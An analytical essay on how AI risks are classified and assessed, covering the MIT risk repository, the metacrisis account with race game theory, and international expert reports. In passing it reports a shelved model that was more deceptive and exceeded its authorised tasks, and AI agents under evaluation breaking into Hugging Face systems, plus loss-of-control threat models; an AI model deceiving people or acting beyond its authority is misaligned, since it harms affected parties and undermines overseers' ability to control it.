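The repository has two taxonomies, and most entries appear in both. The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether people or an AI system cause it, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each category also has an "other" option. For example, if somebody uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, the cause is human, the outcome is intended, and it occurs after deployment.

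The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm:

| Domain | One of its categories | Share of all entries | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Attacks on AI systems | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud and scams | 16% | 73% |
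| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Competitive dynamics | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

The typical source document covers 8 of the 24 categories, and the range is from 1 to 20. A company that works from a single list will therefore probably miss many risks that other people have already described, which may be the most useful thing the repository shows. Only 7% of the documents cover risks from interacting AI systems, and only 3% cover the welfare of AI systems.

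Researchers may still have studied a topic that is missing from the lists. The team excluded documents that covered only one category of risk, because they wanted general classifications. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long and colleagues, appears in their references but is not one of the 74 documents.

They also excluded work that was not in English or that dealt with only one place or sector. Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026), who propose a risk database for India in *ASTRA*, complain that the repository draws largely on Western settings and commercial systems. That is only partly right, since five of its 20 most cited documents have lead authors at Chinese institutions. But their main example, discrimination by caste, points to a real weakness. By the usual test of coverage, the repository includes caste under unfair discrimination based on "race, gender,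 or other sensitive characteristics". But that description would not prompt an auditor in Delhi to test for caste, or to consider that many Indians use initials to hide their caste.

The scheme works well as an index. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project that sorted more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents using the repository's risk categories and other taxonomies. An official can use such an index to find what other governments have written about fraud, for instance.

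Slattery and colleagues also hoped to reduce the number of new taxonomies that repeat old ones, but new taxonomies are still appearing. In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare their survey of AI governance with five earlier ones and find that only theirs has a "unified taxonomy", which consists of intrinsic, derivative and ethical security.

### What happens to one risk

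Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy includes the risk that a language model correctly infers something private about a person. A model can do this from general patterns, even if its training data contained nothing about that person. The taxonomy lists this risk separately from leaks of memorised private data, and marks leaks as "observed" and inference as "anticipated".

In the first round of revision, the repository's team merged leaking private information and correctly inferring it into one category, "compromise of privacy by obtaining, leaking, or correctly inferring sensitive information". A company can reduce leaks by removing personal data from the training set, but this does not stop a model from inferring private information. Someone who sees only the merged category might fix the leaks and think they had solved the inference problem too.

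The label "anticipated" also gave a rough indication of probability, but it soon went out of date. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that the best language model they tested could infer details such as people's location and income from their Reddit posts with about 85% accuracy. The repository's categories don't show the old label, the change, or the severity of a risk. The same category includes a model that guesses someone's home town and one that guesses someone's sexual orientation in a country that punishes homosexuality.

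Disagreements between the sources are harder to trace. In this privacy category, 60% of the entries present an AI system as the cause and 26% present people as the cause. Slattery and colleagues suggest that such a split may mean the subject is contested, or just that it is complex. Two authors who blame different parties for the same leak contradict each other, but if one describes accidental leaks and the other describes data theft, both can be right. A reader has to go back to the documents to find out, because the percentages don't show which is the case.

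Merging loses more of a longer argument. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces six risks step by step from the initial hazard to the final harm, and describes each risk on seven dimensions. The causal taxonomy records only two of those dimensions, intent and the entity responsible, and none of the steps.

Biased hiring software is another example. The repository would list the software's bias under unfair discrimination and a recruiter's habit of following its recommendations under overreliance. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the two together caused the harm, but the repository doesn't connect them.

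Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture the likelihood or severity of risks, or the interactions between them. Readers can easily recover much of what the categories leave out, because the database links each risk to its source, with quotations and page numbers (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*).

### Would other people sort the risks the same way?

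Three members of the team coded the risks, with one person per risk, and discussed some cases with the others. The team measured agreement only on the choice of documents. Two people agreed on 21 of 23 trial records, and on all of the full texts that both checked. These are good results, but they don't show whether two people would put the same risk in the same category. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested this, and call for a test with coders from outside the team.

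Published figures for comparable taxonomies of AI risks and incidents are also scarce. This omission is serious because companies have already built risk controls and software tools on the repository, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. If two companies sort the same risk differently, they may use the same terms but will misunderstand each other when they compare findings.

Some disagreement is likely because the domains overlap and the coders had to choose the single most relevant category for each risk. Disinformation written with AI could go under misinformation or misuse. An AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could go under weapons development or dangerous capabilities. The causal taxonomy has clearer boundaries in theory, but a coder still has to decide whether to attribute a system's bias to the system itself or to the people who trained it.

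Even a few such decisions can change the results for small categories. Competitive dynamics, the category for races between developers, has only about 20 entries. If a second coder moved ten of them to the neighbouring category of governance failure, the share of competitive dynamics would fall by half. Testing the categories would take little work. Two outsiders could sort the same 200 entries, and the team could then calculate kappa for each category and rewrite the definitions where agreement was low.

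### What a count of mentions measures

The repository's percentages depend on how its source documents describe risks, though people tend to read them as facts about AI. In the first version, 51% of the risks were attributed to AI systems and 34% to people. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* summed this up as "it's the machine's fault". In the current version, the figures are 42% and 38%. They changed because the team added documents that described risks differently.

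The counts also depend on how finely an author divides a subject. The first 43 documents yielded about 770 entries, or 18 each. Nine documents added in April 2025 yielded about 600, or 67 each, so on average each has nearly four times as much influence on the percentages. Some teams also appear more than once. Weidinger and colleagues have three papers in the repository, and the 2021 and 2022 papers have the same number of categories and much the same list. Counting documents instead of entries would stop finely divided documents from having more influence, but it would still count some teams more than once.

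Some counts reflect the coding rules. Misinformation is the smallest domain, with 5% of entries, partly because deliberate disinformation is counted under misuse. A funder who relied on that figure would underestimate how much concern there is about false information.

The project has since asked experts directly which risks matter most. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 participants rated how severe the harm from each category would be over the next five years, on a scale from 1 to 5, if nobody took extra precautions. The table compares their five highest ratings with the counts, and adds the two categories with the most entries:

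| Category | Share of entries | Share of documents | Experts' severity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 5% | 26% | 3.49 |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% | 3.49 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 5% | 60% | 3.49 |
| Concentration of power | 4% | 41% | 3.47 |
| False information | 3% | 37% | 3.44 |
| Toxic content | 8% | 33% | Below the top five |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 8% | 56% | Below the top five |

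Setting priorities by the number of entries would put toxic content far ahead of races between developers, while the experts put the races near the top. The experts may be wrong, and their five highest ratings are within 0.05 of each other, so the exact order means little. But the experts were asked about severity, which the lists were not compiled to measure.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative makes this distinction itself. In its guide for AI assistants, it tells them to use the repository for questions about which risks exist and the expert survey for questions about which matter most. Slattery and colleagues are less careful in one passage, where they suggest that regulators could address the "37% of risks" attributed to human decisions with training requirements, and the 42% attributed to AI systems with technical standards. Training and standards may both be good ideas, but the percentages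 only describe the wording of risk lists in 74 documents.

Readers could make a similar mistake with the survey's numbers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without extra precautions, where a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this conclusion because they did not ask about the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, so the calculation could count a single attack with an AI-designed biological weapon twice, once under weapons and once under dangerous capabilities.

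## The metacrisis account of AI risk

Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American social philosopher, offers an explanation of why AI risks arise, which a merged list of them does not. He traces AI risks, ecological damage and failing institutions to the same few causes and thinks that AI speeds them all up. He and others call these problems and their shared causes the metacrisis. Schmachtenberger works on strategy for the Consilience Project, a publication of the Civilization Research Institute. The Consilience Project's *About the Project* presents the metacrisis as a possible "unified theory for making sense of the world as it is now".

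### One set of causes

In a 2023 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger traced the metacrisis to people getting steadily better at achieving narrow goals, which leave out most of what matters. One of his examples is an anti-hunger organisation whose budget depends on how many people it feeds. It may promote fertilisers that create dead zones in the oceans, because its budget does not depend on the oceans. He regards economic growth as a side effect of everyone pursuing such goals.

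Rivalry then spreads the harmful methods. Schmachtenberger imagines hunters who refuse to use the plough because they would have to castrate and beat animals they revere. Their neighbours adopt it, grow more food, have more children and win the wars. New technology also gives people more power to destroy. He thinks AI is unusual because it improves almost every other technology. AI can help people design drugs, viruses, drones and better computer chips, whereas a nuclear weapon doesn't help anyone design a virus.

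AI could also speed up ecological damage, for example by making it profitable to mine low-grade ore. This is a case of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases the total use of a resource. The paradox does not always hold. If AI halves the fuel that lorries burn per kilometre and firms then drive them 50% further, fuel use still falls by a quarter. It rises only if firms drive them more than twice as far. Economists can measure how much the distance changes.

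Schmachtenberger says that the underlying drivers "overdetermine failure". A government that prevented an AI disaster would still face engineered viruses and ruined soils, so it would gain only a little time. He calls the two likely futures attractors, and Rebel Wisdom's *In Search of the Third Attractor* describes them as chaotic breakdown and authoritarian control. They are connected because a power strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also oppress everyone. Schmachtenberger wants a "third attractor", a way of making decisions together that is wiser than today's markets and democracies and has no central ruler, human or artificial. So far he has listed what a solution must achieve but has not designed one.

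### The trap as a game

The most precise part of the account is the "multipolar trap", in which competition leaves everyone worse off, but anyone who stops competing alone does even worse. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) popularised the idea. In one of its examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each could earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. If every farm runs a filter for $300 a month, they each earn $700. But a farmer who then switches off the filter earns $999, so the others have a reason to do the same.

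Alexander hoped that a benevolent superintelligence would protect human values from this kind of competition. Schmachtenberger agrees with him about the trap but would count rule by a central AI as one of the two bad futures.

For AI, suppose that two companies each choose between restraint and racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B restrains | B races |
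|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

Now suppose a company that races faces an expected penalty *p*, the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Racing then yields 4 − *p* against a restrained rival and 1 − *p* against a racing one. Restraint is better in the first case if 3 > 4 − *p*, and in the second if 0 > 1 − *p*. Both conditions simplify to *p* > 1. A penalty of 5 is too weak if inspectors catch one offender in ten, since *p* is 0.5, but enough if they catch three in ten.

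Companies that face each other repeatedly may restrain themselves without a penalty. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and races from then on. A company that breaks the truce gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *q*, there will be *q* / (1 − *q*) more rounds on average, so keeping the truce is better when *q* is above one third. This reasoning fails if companies can't see what their rivals are doing, or if they think the first to build a very powerful AI will win permanently, because they would then expect no later rounds.

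Schmachtenberger accepts much of this. He says agreement is a way out of a multipolar trap, but is hard to reach between countries because no world police force can enforce it and each side may suspect the other of cheating. The game adds a prediction about when escape should be possible, but it does not depend on the rest of his account. Game theorists have studied this pattern since the 1950s, and *Metacrisis as a framework for AI governance*, a forum post, notes a significant overlap between metacrisis theory and existing research on AI governance. Even if the game predicts well, that is not evidence that ecological damage and AI risk share a root.

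### Fixes that move the harm

The best argument for treating the problems together is that people who fix one of them often create another. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) gives the example of Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, who in 1921 stopped "knocking" in car engines by adding lead to petrol. The last country to ban leaded petrol for cars did so a century later. Judged only by how well engines ran, the additive was a success, but the article cites an estimate that lead poisoning caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019 alone.

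Midgley later helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which replaced toxic and flammable gases in refrigerators but turned out to destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase them out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. According to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), the treaty worked because it combined binding deadlines with trade sanctions against countries that stayed out and a fund that helped poorer countries switch to alternatives. In the game's terms, the sanctions were a penalty for racing and the fund raised the payoff for restraint. Substitutes also made it less tempting to keep making CFCs. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* notes that DuPont, a major producer, pushed for regulation only after it had found substitutes it could sell.

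The Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* (2025) uses the same story to show how vested interests shape the solution. The first substitutes, HCFCs, still damaged the ozone layer somewhat. The next, HFCs, did not damage it but were "even worse for atmospheric warming". The institute uses cases like this to argue that standard solutions tend to create worse problems, and that the change humanity now needs has no historical precedent.

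This claim about moved harm can be checked:

- **Did the harm move?** Yes, in part. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports that production of HFCs was rising rapidly because they replaced the banned gases.
- **Was the new harm as large as the old?** For the most widely used HFC, it was far smaller. By the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 figures, a tonne of HFC-134a causes about 13% as much warming over a century as a tonne of CFC-12, the gas it replaced in car air conditioners.
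- **Did anyone repair it?** Governments agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs too, in the Kigali Amendment, which the main text of *Reality Check* leaves out. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) puts the benefit at up to 0.4°C of avoided warming by 2100.

IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) estimates that the treaty as a whole will avoid 2.5°C of warming by then. IGSD supports the treaty and its estimate may be too high, but even a much smaller figure would count against the view that this solution left the world worse off. The more modest claim, that a fix can move harm and needs watching afterwards, still holds. The game's emphasis on detection is also still justified, because unexpected emissions of CFC-11, which the treaty had already phased out, exposed weaknesses in detection.

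The Civilization Research Institute makes a good reply, that CFCs brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue, while AI is central to many of the world's most valuable companies. In the game, this means a higher payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is 10 instead of 4, the expected penalty has to exceed 7 to deter it. The Montreal Protocol is therefore evidence that such traps can be escaped, but not that the same measures would be strong enough for AI.

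### Restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

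On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

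OpenAI's shelved model is evidence against the simplest reading of the metacrisis, that a company in a race cannot hold back without falling behind. On that reading, we would expect OpenAI to have released the model on time. The proposals are weaker evidence because, as of early December, neither company has had to give anything up for them.

A more careful reading is that companies show restraint when it benefits them. The shelved model fits this, since an AI agent that deceives its users and exceeds its authority is also a bad product, and OpenAI may have given up little by waiting. But almost any decision would fit if people estimated the benefits afterwards. Schmachtenberger's complaint that companies keep the gains and pass on the losses suggests a more testable prediction, that they will delay models whose faults hurt paying customers but release models whose dangers fall mainly on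 other people. Researchers could test this by collecting descriptions of faults found before release and asking judges who would bear the harm, without telling them which models the company delayed.

Read most broadly, the metacrisis account fits every outcome, so it fails Popper's test of falsifiability. If the companies' talks fail, the companies are caught in the trap. If the talks succeed, a few companies control the most powerful technology in the world, which looks like a step towards the authoritarian future. If a company shelves a model and soon releases a successor, a supporter can call the first decision public relations and the second proof of the race. Only the third attractor would count as real progress, and nobody has described it well enough for anyone to recognise it.

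Schmachtenberger rejects the argument that the race is unstoppable. In a later interview on The Great Simplification (2024), he called it the most striking case of motivated reasoning he had ever seen, because the people who make it profit from racing. Signs of restraint in 2026 support him on this point. But he also has to say how much of the race comes from self-serving belief and how much from the trap, in which racing is the best move even for someone who sees the situation clearly. If belief matters more, persuading a few executives could slow the race, but if the trap matters more, slowing it would require penalties.

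Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which they train models by rewarding success at tasks. Supporters of the metacrisis account can therefore make a prediction before any limit is adopted. They should expect companies under the limit to move spending to reinforcement learning, and the models' other abilities to keep improving about as fast as before. If those abilities also improved more slowly, the limit would have worked without moving the problem.

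### Protection from counterexamples

The Civilization Research Institute concedes some successes, such as the near-eradication of Guinea worm disease, and attributes them partly to the absence of powerful opponents. That condition is fair and testable. The Institute also concedes that many charts show improvement, but says that in full context none of these trends meaningfully counters its core argument.

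The institute says that about as many people live in extreme poverty today as in 1800. The world's population has grown about eightfold since then, which implies that the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen by about seven eighths. People can reasonably disagree about whether the number or the share matters more, but a writer who chooses between them after seeing the data can find decline almost anywhere.

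The institute also argues that the current system has conditioned the minds of successful people, who "will have the hardest time recognizing this dynamic", so an AI executive who disagrees seems to confirm the theory. *Mapping an Ecology of Integrative Approaches to Addressing the Metacrisis* (2025), published by Integral Life, similarly blames "cognitive-epistemic constraints" for the inadequacy of modern and postmodern approaches. Wilber answered his critics in much the same way.

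### One cause or many

Jonathan Rowson, a British writer and chess grandmaster, uses the word "metacrisis" differently. In *Tasting the Pickle* (2021), he distinguishes several meta-crises, including the lack of any "we" that could act for the whole world. He regards "everything is connected" as a pretence if people use it to avoid explaining the connections, and calls the attempt to capture the meta-crisis in a single notion "a kind of trap". He also cites Ostrom's evidence that people do solve collective action problems.

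Two years later, Rowson's *Prefixing the World* (2023) described the metacrisis as a root cause "at once singular and plural", a many-sided delusion about reality with spiritual roots. This is harder to test than Schmachtenberger's version, where researchers can look for rivalry and measure its effects, because a cause that is both one and many is consistent with however many causes they find.

Rowson prefers "metacrisis" to "polycrisis", the more common term for several crises that make one another worse. In *Mind over matter*, Homer-Dixon and Shipman defend "polycrisis" on behalf of the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre. They hold that the world's problems do not have a single cause and that any attempt to find one is reductionist. Calling these problems a polycrisis does not settle whether they share a cause, since separate problems sometimes do. Lead in petrol, for example,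 harmed both people's hearts and children's minds. Doctors could establish this by measuring the lead in people's blood, but nobody has a comparable way to measure a civilisation's delusions.

In *Global Polycrisis* (2024), Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues try to specify how crises combine. In their framework, a global crisis begins when a fast trigger combines with slow stresses to push a system out of its established state. Crises can become linked because the systems share a stress, because one failure sets off another, or because the systems keep disturbing each other. For example, if most banks came to rely on the same AI model to decide when to sell, that reliance would be a slow stress. One bad forecast, the trigger, could make them all sell at once. The framework suggests that the same forecast would do much less damage if banks used different models. Regulators could test this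 prediction in a simulation.

Rowson reports the historian Niall Ferguson's objection that a polycrisis is "just history", and Vinay Gupta's complaint that the word lets people in power hide their failures behind complexity. In *Polycrisis* (2023), the anthropologists Henig and Knight ask whether "polycrisis" is only "sleek packaging" for a messy world. Lawrence and colleagues can answer these critics if they measure the stresses before a crisis, because afterwards anyone can find a stress that seems to explain it.

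### Slow damage and lost influence

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also co-wrote the proposal to bridge AI safety and ethics, applies similar reasoning to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. On the "decisive" view, the danger is a sudden takeover by a very powerful AI. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" route, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

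This account gives some of the harms that ethics researchers study a place in the argument about catastrophe, and it explains why those harms might matter more in combination. The main difficulty is that societies also repair themselves. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and can no longer survive a major shock once it falls to 40. If AI removes 3 points a year and repairs restore 2, the society reaches 40 after 60 years, but if repairs restore 3, it never does. Kasirzadeh describes a possible route to collapse but does not estimate these rates, so the argument shows that the danger is possible but not how likely it is.

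In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control without a takeover or a single shock. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them. The losses can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their profits to lobby against taxes that would support the unemployed. Competition contributes to the problem in both this account and Schmachtenberger's, but Kulveit and colleagues specify that what changes is how much institutions need people. They also suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy.

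One objection is that people could still vote, own the companies, and ask AI systems that follow their instructions to warn them when they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that ownership and votes are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them. Countries with large oil revenues offer a rough comparison, because their governments also depend less on taxing citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people's taxes, although Norway still needs its people to do most of the work. The theory would be much weaker if AI replaced most workers in several democracies and their governments remained as responsive to voters as before.

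## Expert consensus reports on AI

Governments that want one account of AI risk have mostly asked committees of experts for it, rather than philosophers such as Schmachtenberger. The two international committees now doing this work are the group that writes the *International AI Safety Report* and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Their members summarise research and don't offer a theory of their own. Where experts disagree, somebody has to decide whether to print both views, find wording everyone can accept, or leave the subject out.

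### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The report originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Under the rules set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair picks the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has the final say on scope and wording. Each government that attended the summit nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts but cannot overrule the chair.

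A team of more than 30 wrote the drafts of the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read them first, then the panel, the senior advisers, civil society groups and companies. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses, but Bengio and colleagues state that the writers had full discretion over the content. The senior advisers include both Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of such warnings.

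The rules require the writers to acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement" among experts. If panel members cannot agree on the text, the chair decides, and members who still object may put their view in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government wrote these rules for the first two versions, but its notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), last updated in July 2025, still describes them.

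The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) has a one-page appendix called "Differing views". The 2026 edition has no such appendix. Perhaps nobody asked for one, or the writers dealt with every objection in the text, but readers can't tell which. The rules also allow only the panel to record an objection, so a writer or senior adviser who loses an argument has no space to say so.

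### Three disagreements in the 2026 edition

Experts disagree most about loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They write that some experts "consider such scenarios implausible", while others think them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity". They cite publications on each side and explain that sceptics believe either that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. They attribute the dispute to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it.

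Both sides could probably accept that description. But Bengio and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". A sceptic who thinks AI will never have the abilities this would require does not regard the likelihood as uncertain. Bengio and colleagues also write that policymakers working on the problem "must prepare for a risk whose likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". This is their own position rather than a summary of the other two, though it may well be sensible to prepare when experts are divided.

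The passage on jobs is better. According to Bengio and colleagues, some economists "predict modest macroeconomic effects", with little change in total employment. Others argue that wages and employment will fall significantly if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. One person could accept both claims by expecting AI to fall short of that level, so the dispute is about whether AI will reach it. The writers acknowledge this, attributing the disagreement partly to different assumptions about whether AI will do nearly everything more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. A finance ministry could use these assumptions to decide what to measure.

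On a third question, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up enough to fit the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. Estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. That figure probably comes from the superforecasters, since the specialists were already at 20%. If so, much of the superforecasters' doubt is about whether AI will get that good at research.

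The numbers also show how far apart the two groups are. But readers of the passage on loss of control cannot tell whether the sceptics make up half the field or a tenth. Although a camp's size does not make it right, an official would want to know it.

### What the report leaves out

In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, published a paper that praised the report's early work but criticised its "narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders, and short initial mandate". Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, had described the interim version as taking "a broad view on AI safety", from biased output to loss of control. Both descriptions are fair, because the report covered many kinds of risk but only from general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks.

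The project has continued past its first mandate, but the 2026 edition no longer covers subjects such as bias and the environment. Bengio defends the change in the foreword, writing that it followed extensive consultation, that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the narrower report complements the UN panel's work.

This is a reasonable division of labour, and a footnote discloses the boundary judgement by listing what is missing. But AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers disagree about how much attention bias deserves compared with loss of control, and a document that excludes bias from its scope cannot describe both sides of that argument.

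### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They serve three years and must publish an annual report, as Leila Minkara explains on the website of the UN's information centre in Washington.

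The United States also declined to back the 2026 edition of the safety report, so the government with the most power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supports neither project. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the general difficulty is that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

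Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Because he also chairs the safety report, agreement between the panel and the report is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains, including economic effects, the environment, human rights, child safety and security. The panel therefore covers some of what Bengio and colleagues left out.

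Two weeks later, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticised the definition of AI on which the 40 experts had agreed. It resembles earlier definitions by the OECD and the European Union, but he thinks it does more to obscure the role of the people who design AI, which he blames on an attempt to be neutral. He also quotes a bullet point on page 38 of the same report that names "design and deployment decisions" as the primary drivers of harm. So the panel did not deny human responsibility, and a definition of a technology need not mention who makes it. Still, governments are more likely to copy the definition into law than the bullet point.

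In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that the panel does not predict severe loss of control, but does not take the uncertainty as evidence that people will keep control either. That wording accommodates both sides. Bengio makes a stronger claim in the release, that the three conditions for loss of control (a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) "all came together in a real system".

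A sceptic could answer that people stopped the agents, as sceptics had predicted. The panel replies that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people could stop agents that are more capable and harder to monitor.

The two committees also define loss of control differently. For the panel, it means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the February report, the term applies only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An incident that people managed to stop could meet the first definition but probably not the second. A reader comparing the two documents might think the experts had become more worried, when part of the difference was in the definition.

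Before the UN settled the panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that the panel publish notes of dissenting opinions. It also suggested letting an advisory council revise the report's language, with a two-thirds majority for each amendment. But a group that votes on statements one at a time can contradict itself.

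### How three experts can contradict themselves

Suppose three experts have to report on an AI system that could shut down a power grid. They consider three statements: that such a system will arrive by 2030, that safeguards would then fail, and that both will happen. The experts all agree that the third statement is true only if the first two are.

| | The capability will arrive | Safeguards would then fail | Both |
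|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each expert is consistent, the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This problem is called the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) illustrates it with three judges who must decide whether there was a contract and whether the defendant broke it. Mongin (2018) notes that it can also arise in an expert committee.

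List and Pettit proved that the fault is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group wants a verdict on every statement, without contradictions, and accepts whatever follows from its verdicts. No procedure can guarantee this while also meeting three conditions:

- It works for any combination of consistent views that the members might hold.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It decides each statement only from the members' views on that statement, and by the same rule for all statements.

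A two-thirds rule would not help the three experts, because two of the three already meet it. In a body of 40, the rule requires 27 votes. If 27 members accept the first premise and 27 accept the second, at least 14 accept both (27 + 27 − 40). At most 26 can then reject the conclusion, one too few. But Bengio's argument about loss of control has three conditions. If 27 members accept each condition, as few as one might accept all three, and the other 39 could reject the conclusion.

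Committees can avoid the contradiction by giving something up. The three experts could vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion, but they would then announce a disaster that two of them do not expect. They could vote only on the conclusion, but that would hide that B and C reject it for opposite reasons. In the safety report, the experts give up equal weight, since the chair has the last word. A chair can keep the text consistent, but on disputed points it will then reflect the chair's views. Averaging the experts' probabilities would not solve the problem, since it can also produce a position that none of them holds.

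A committee could also print only what every member accepts. The result would be consistent as long as each member's views are, but it would leave out any point of disagreement. The climate panel's experience shows how misleading such omissions can be.

### The climate panel and the missing ice

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research for governments since 1990. In the summary of its 2007 report, it projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The range came from computer models that included the expansion of warmer water, the melting of glaciers and the slow response of ice sheets. It left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would flow into the sea faster and faster, because the models could not represent this.

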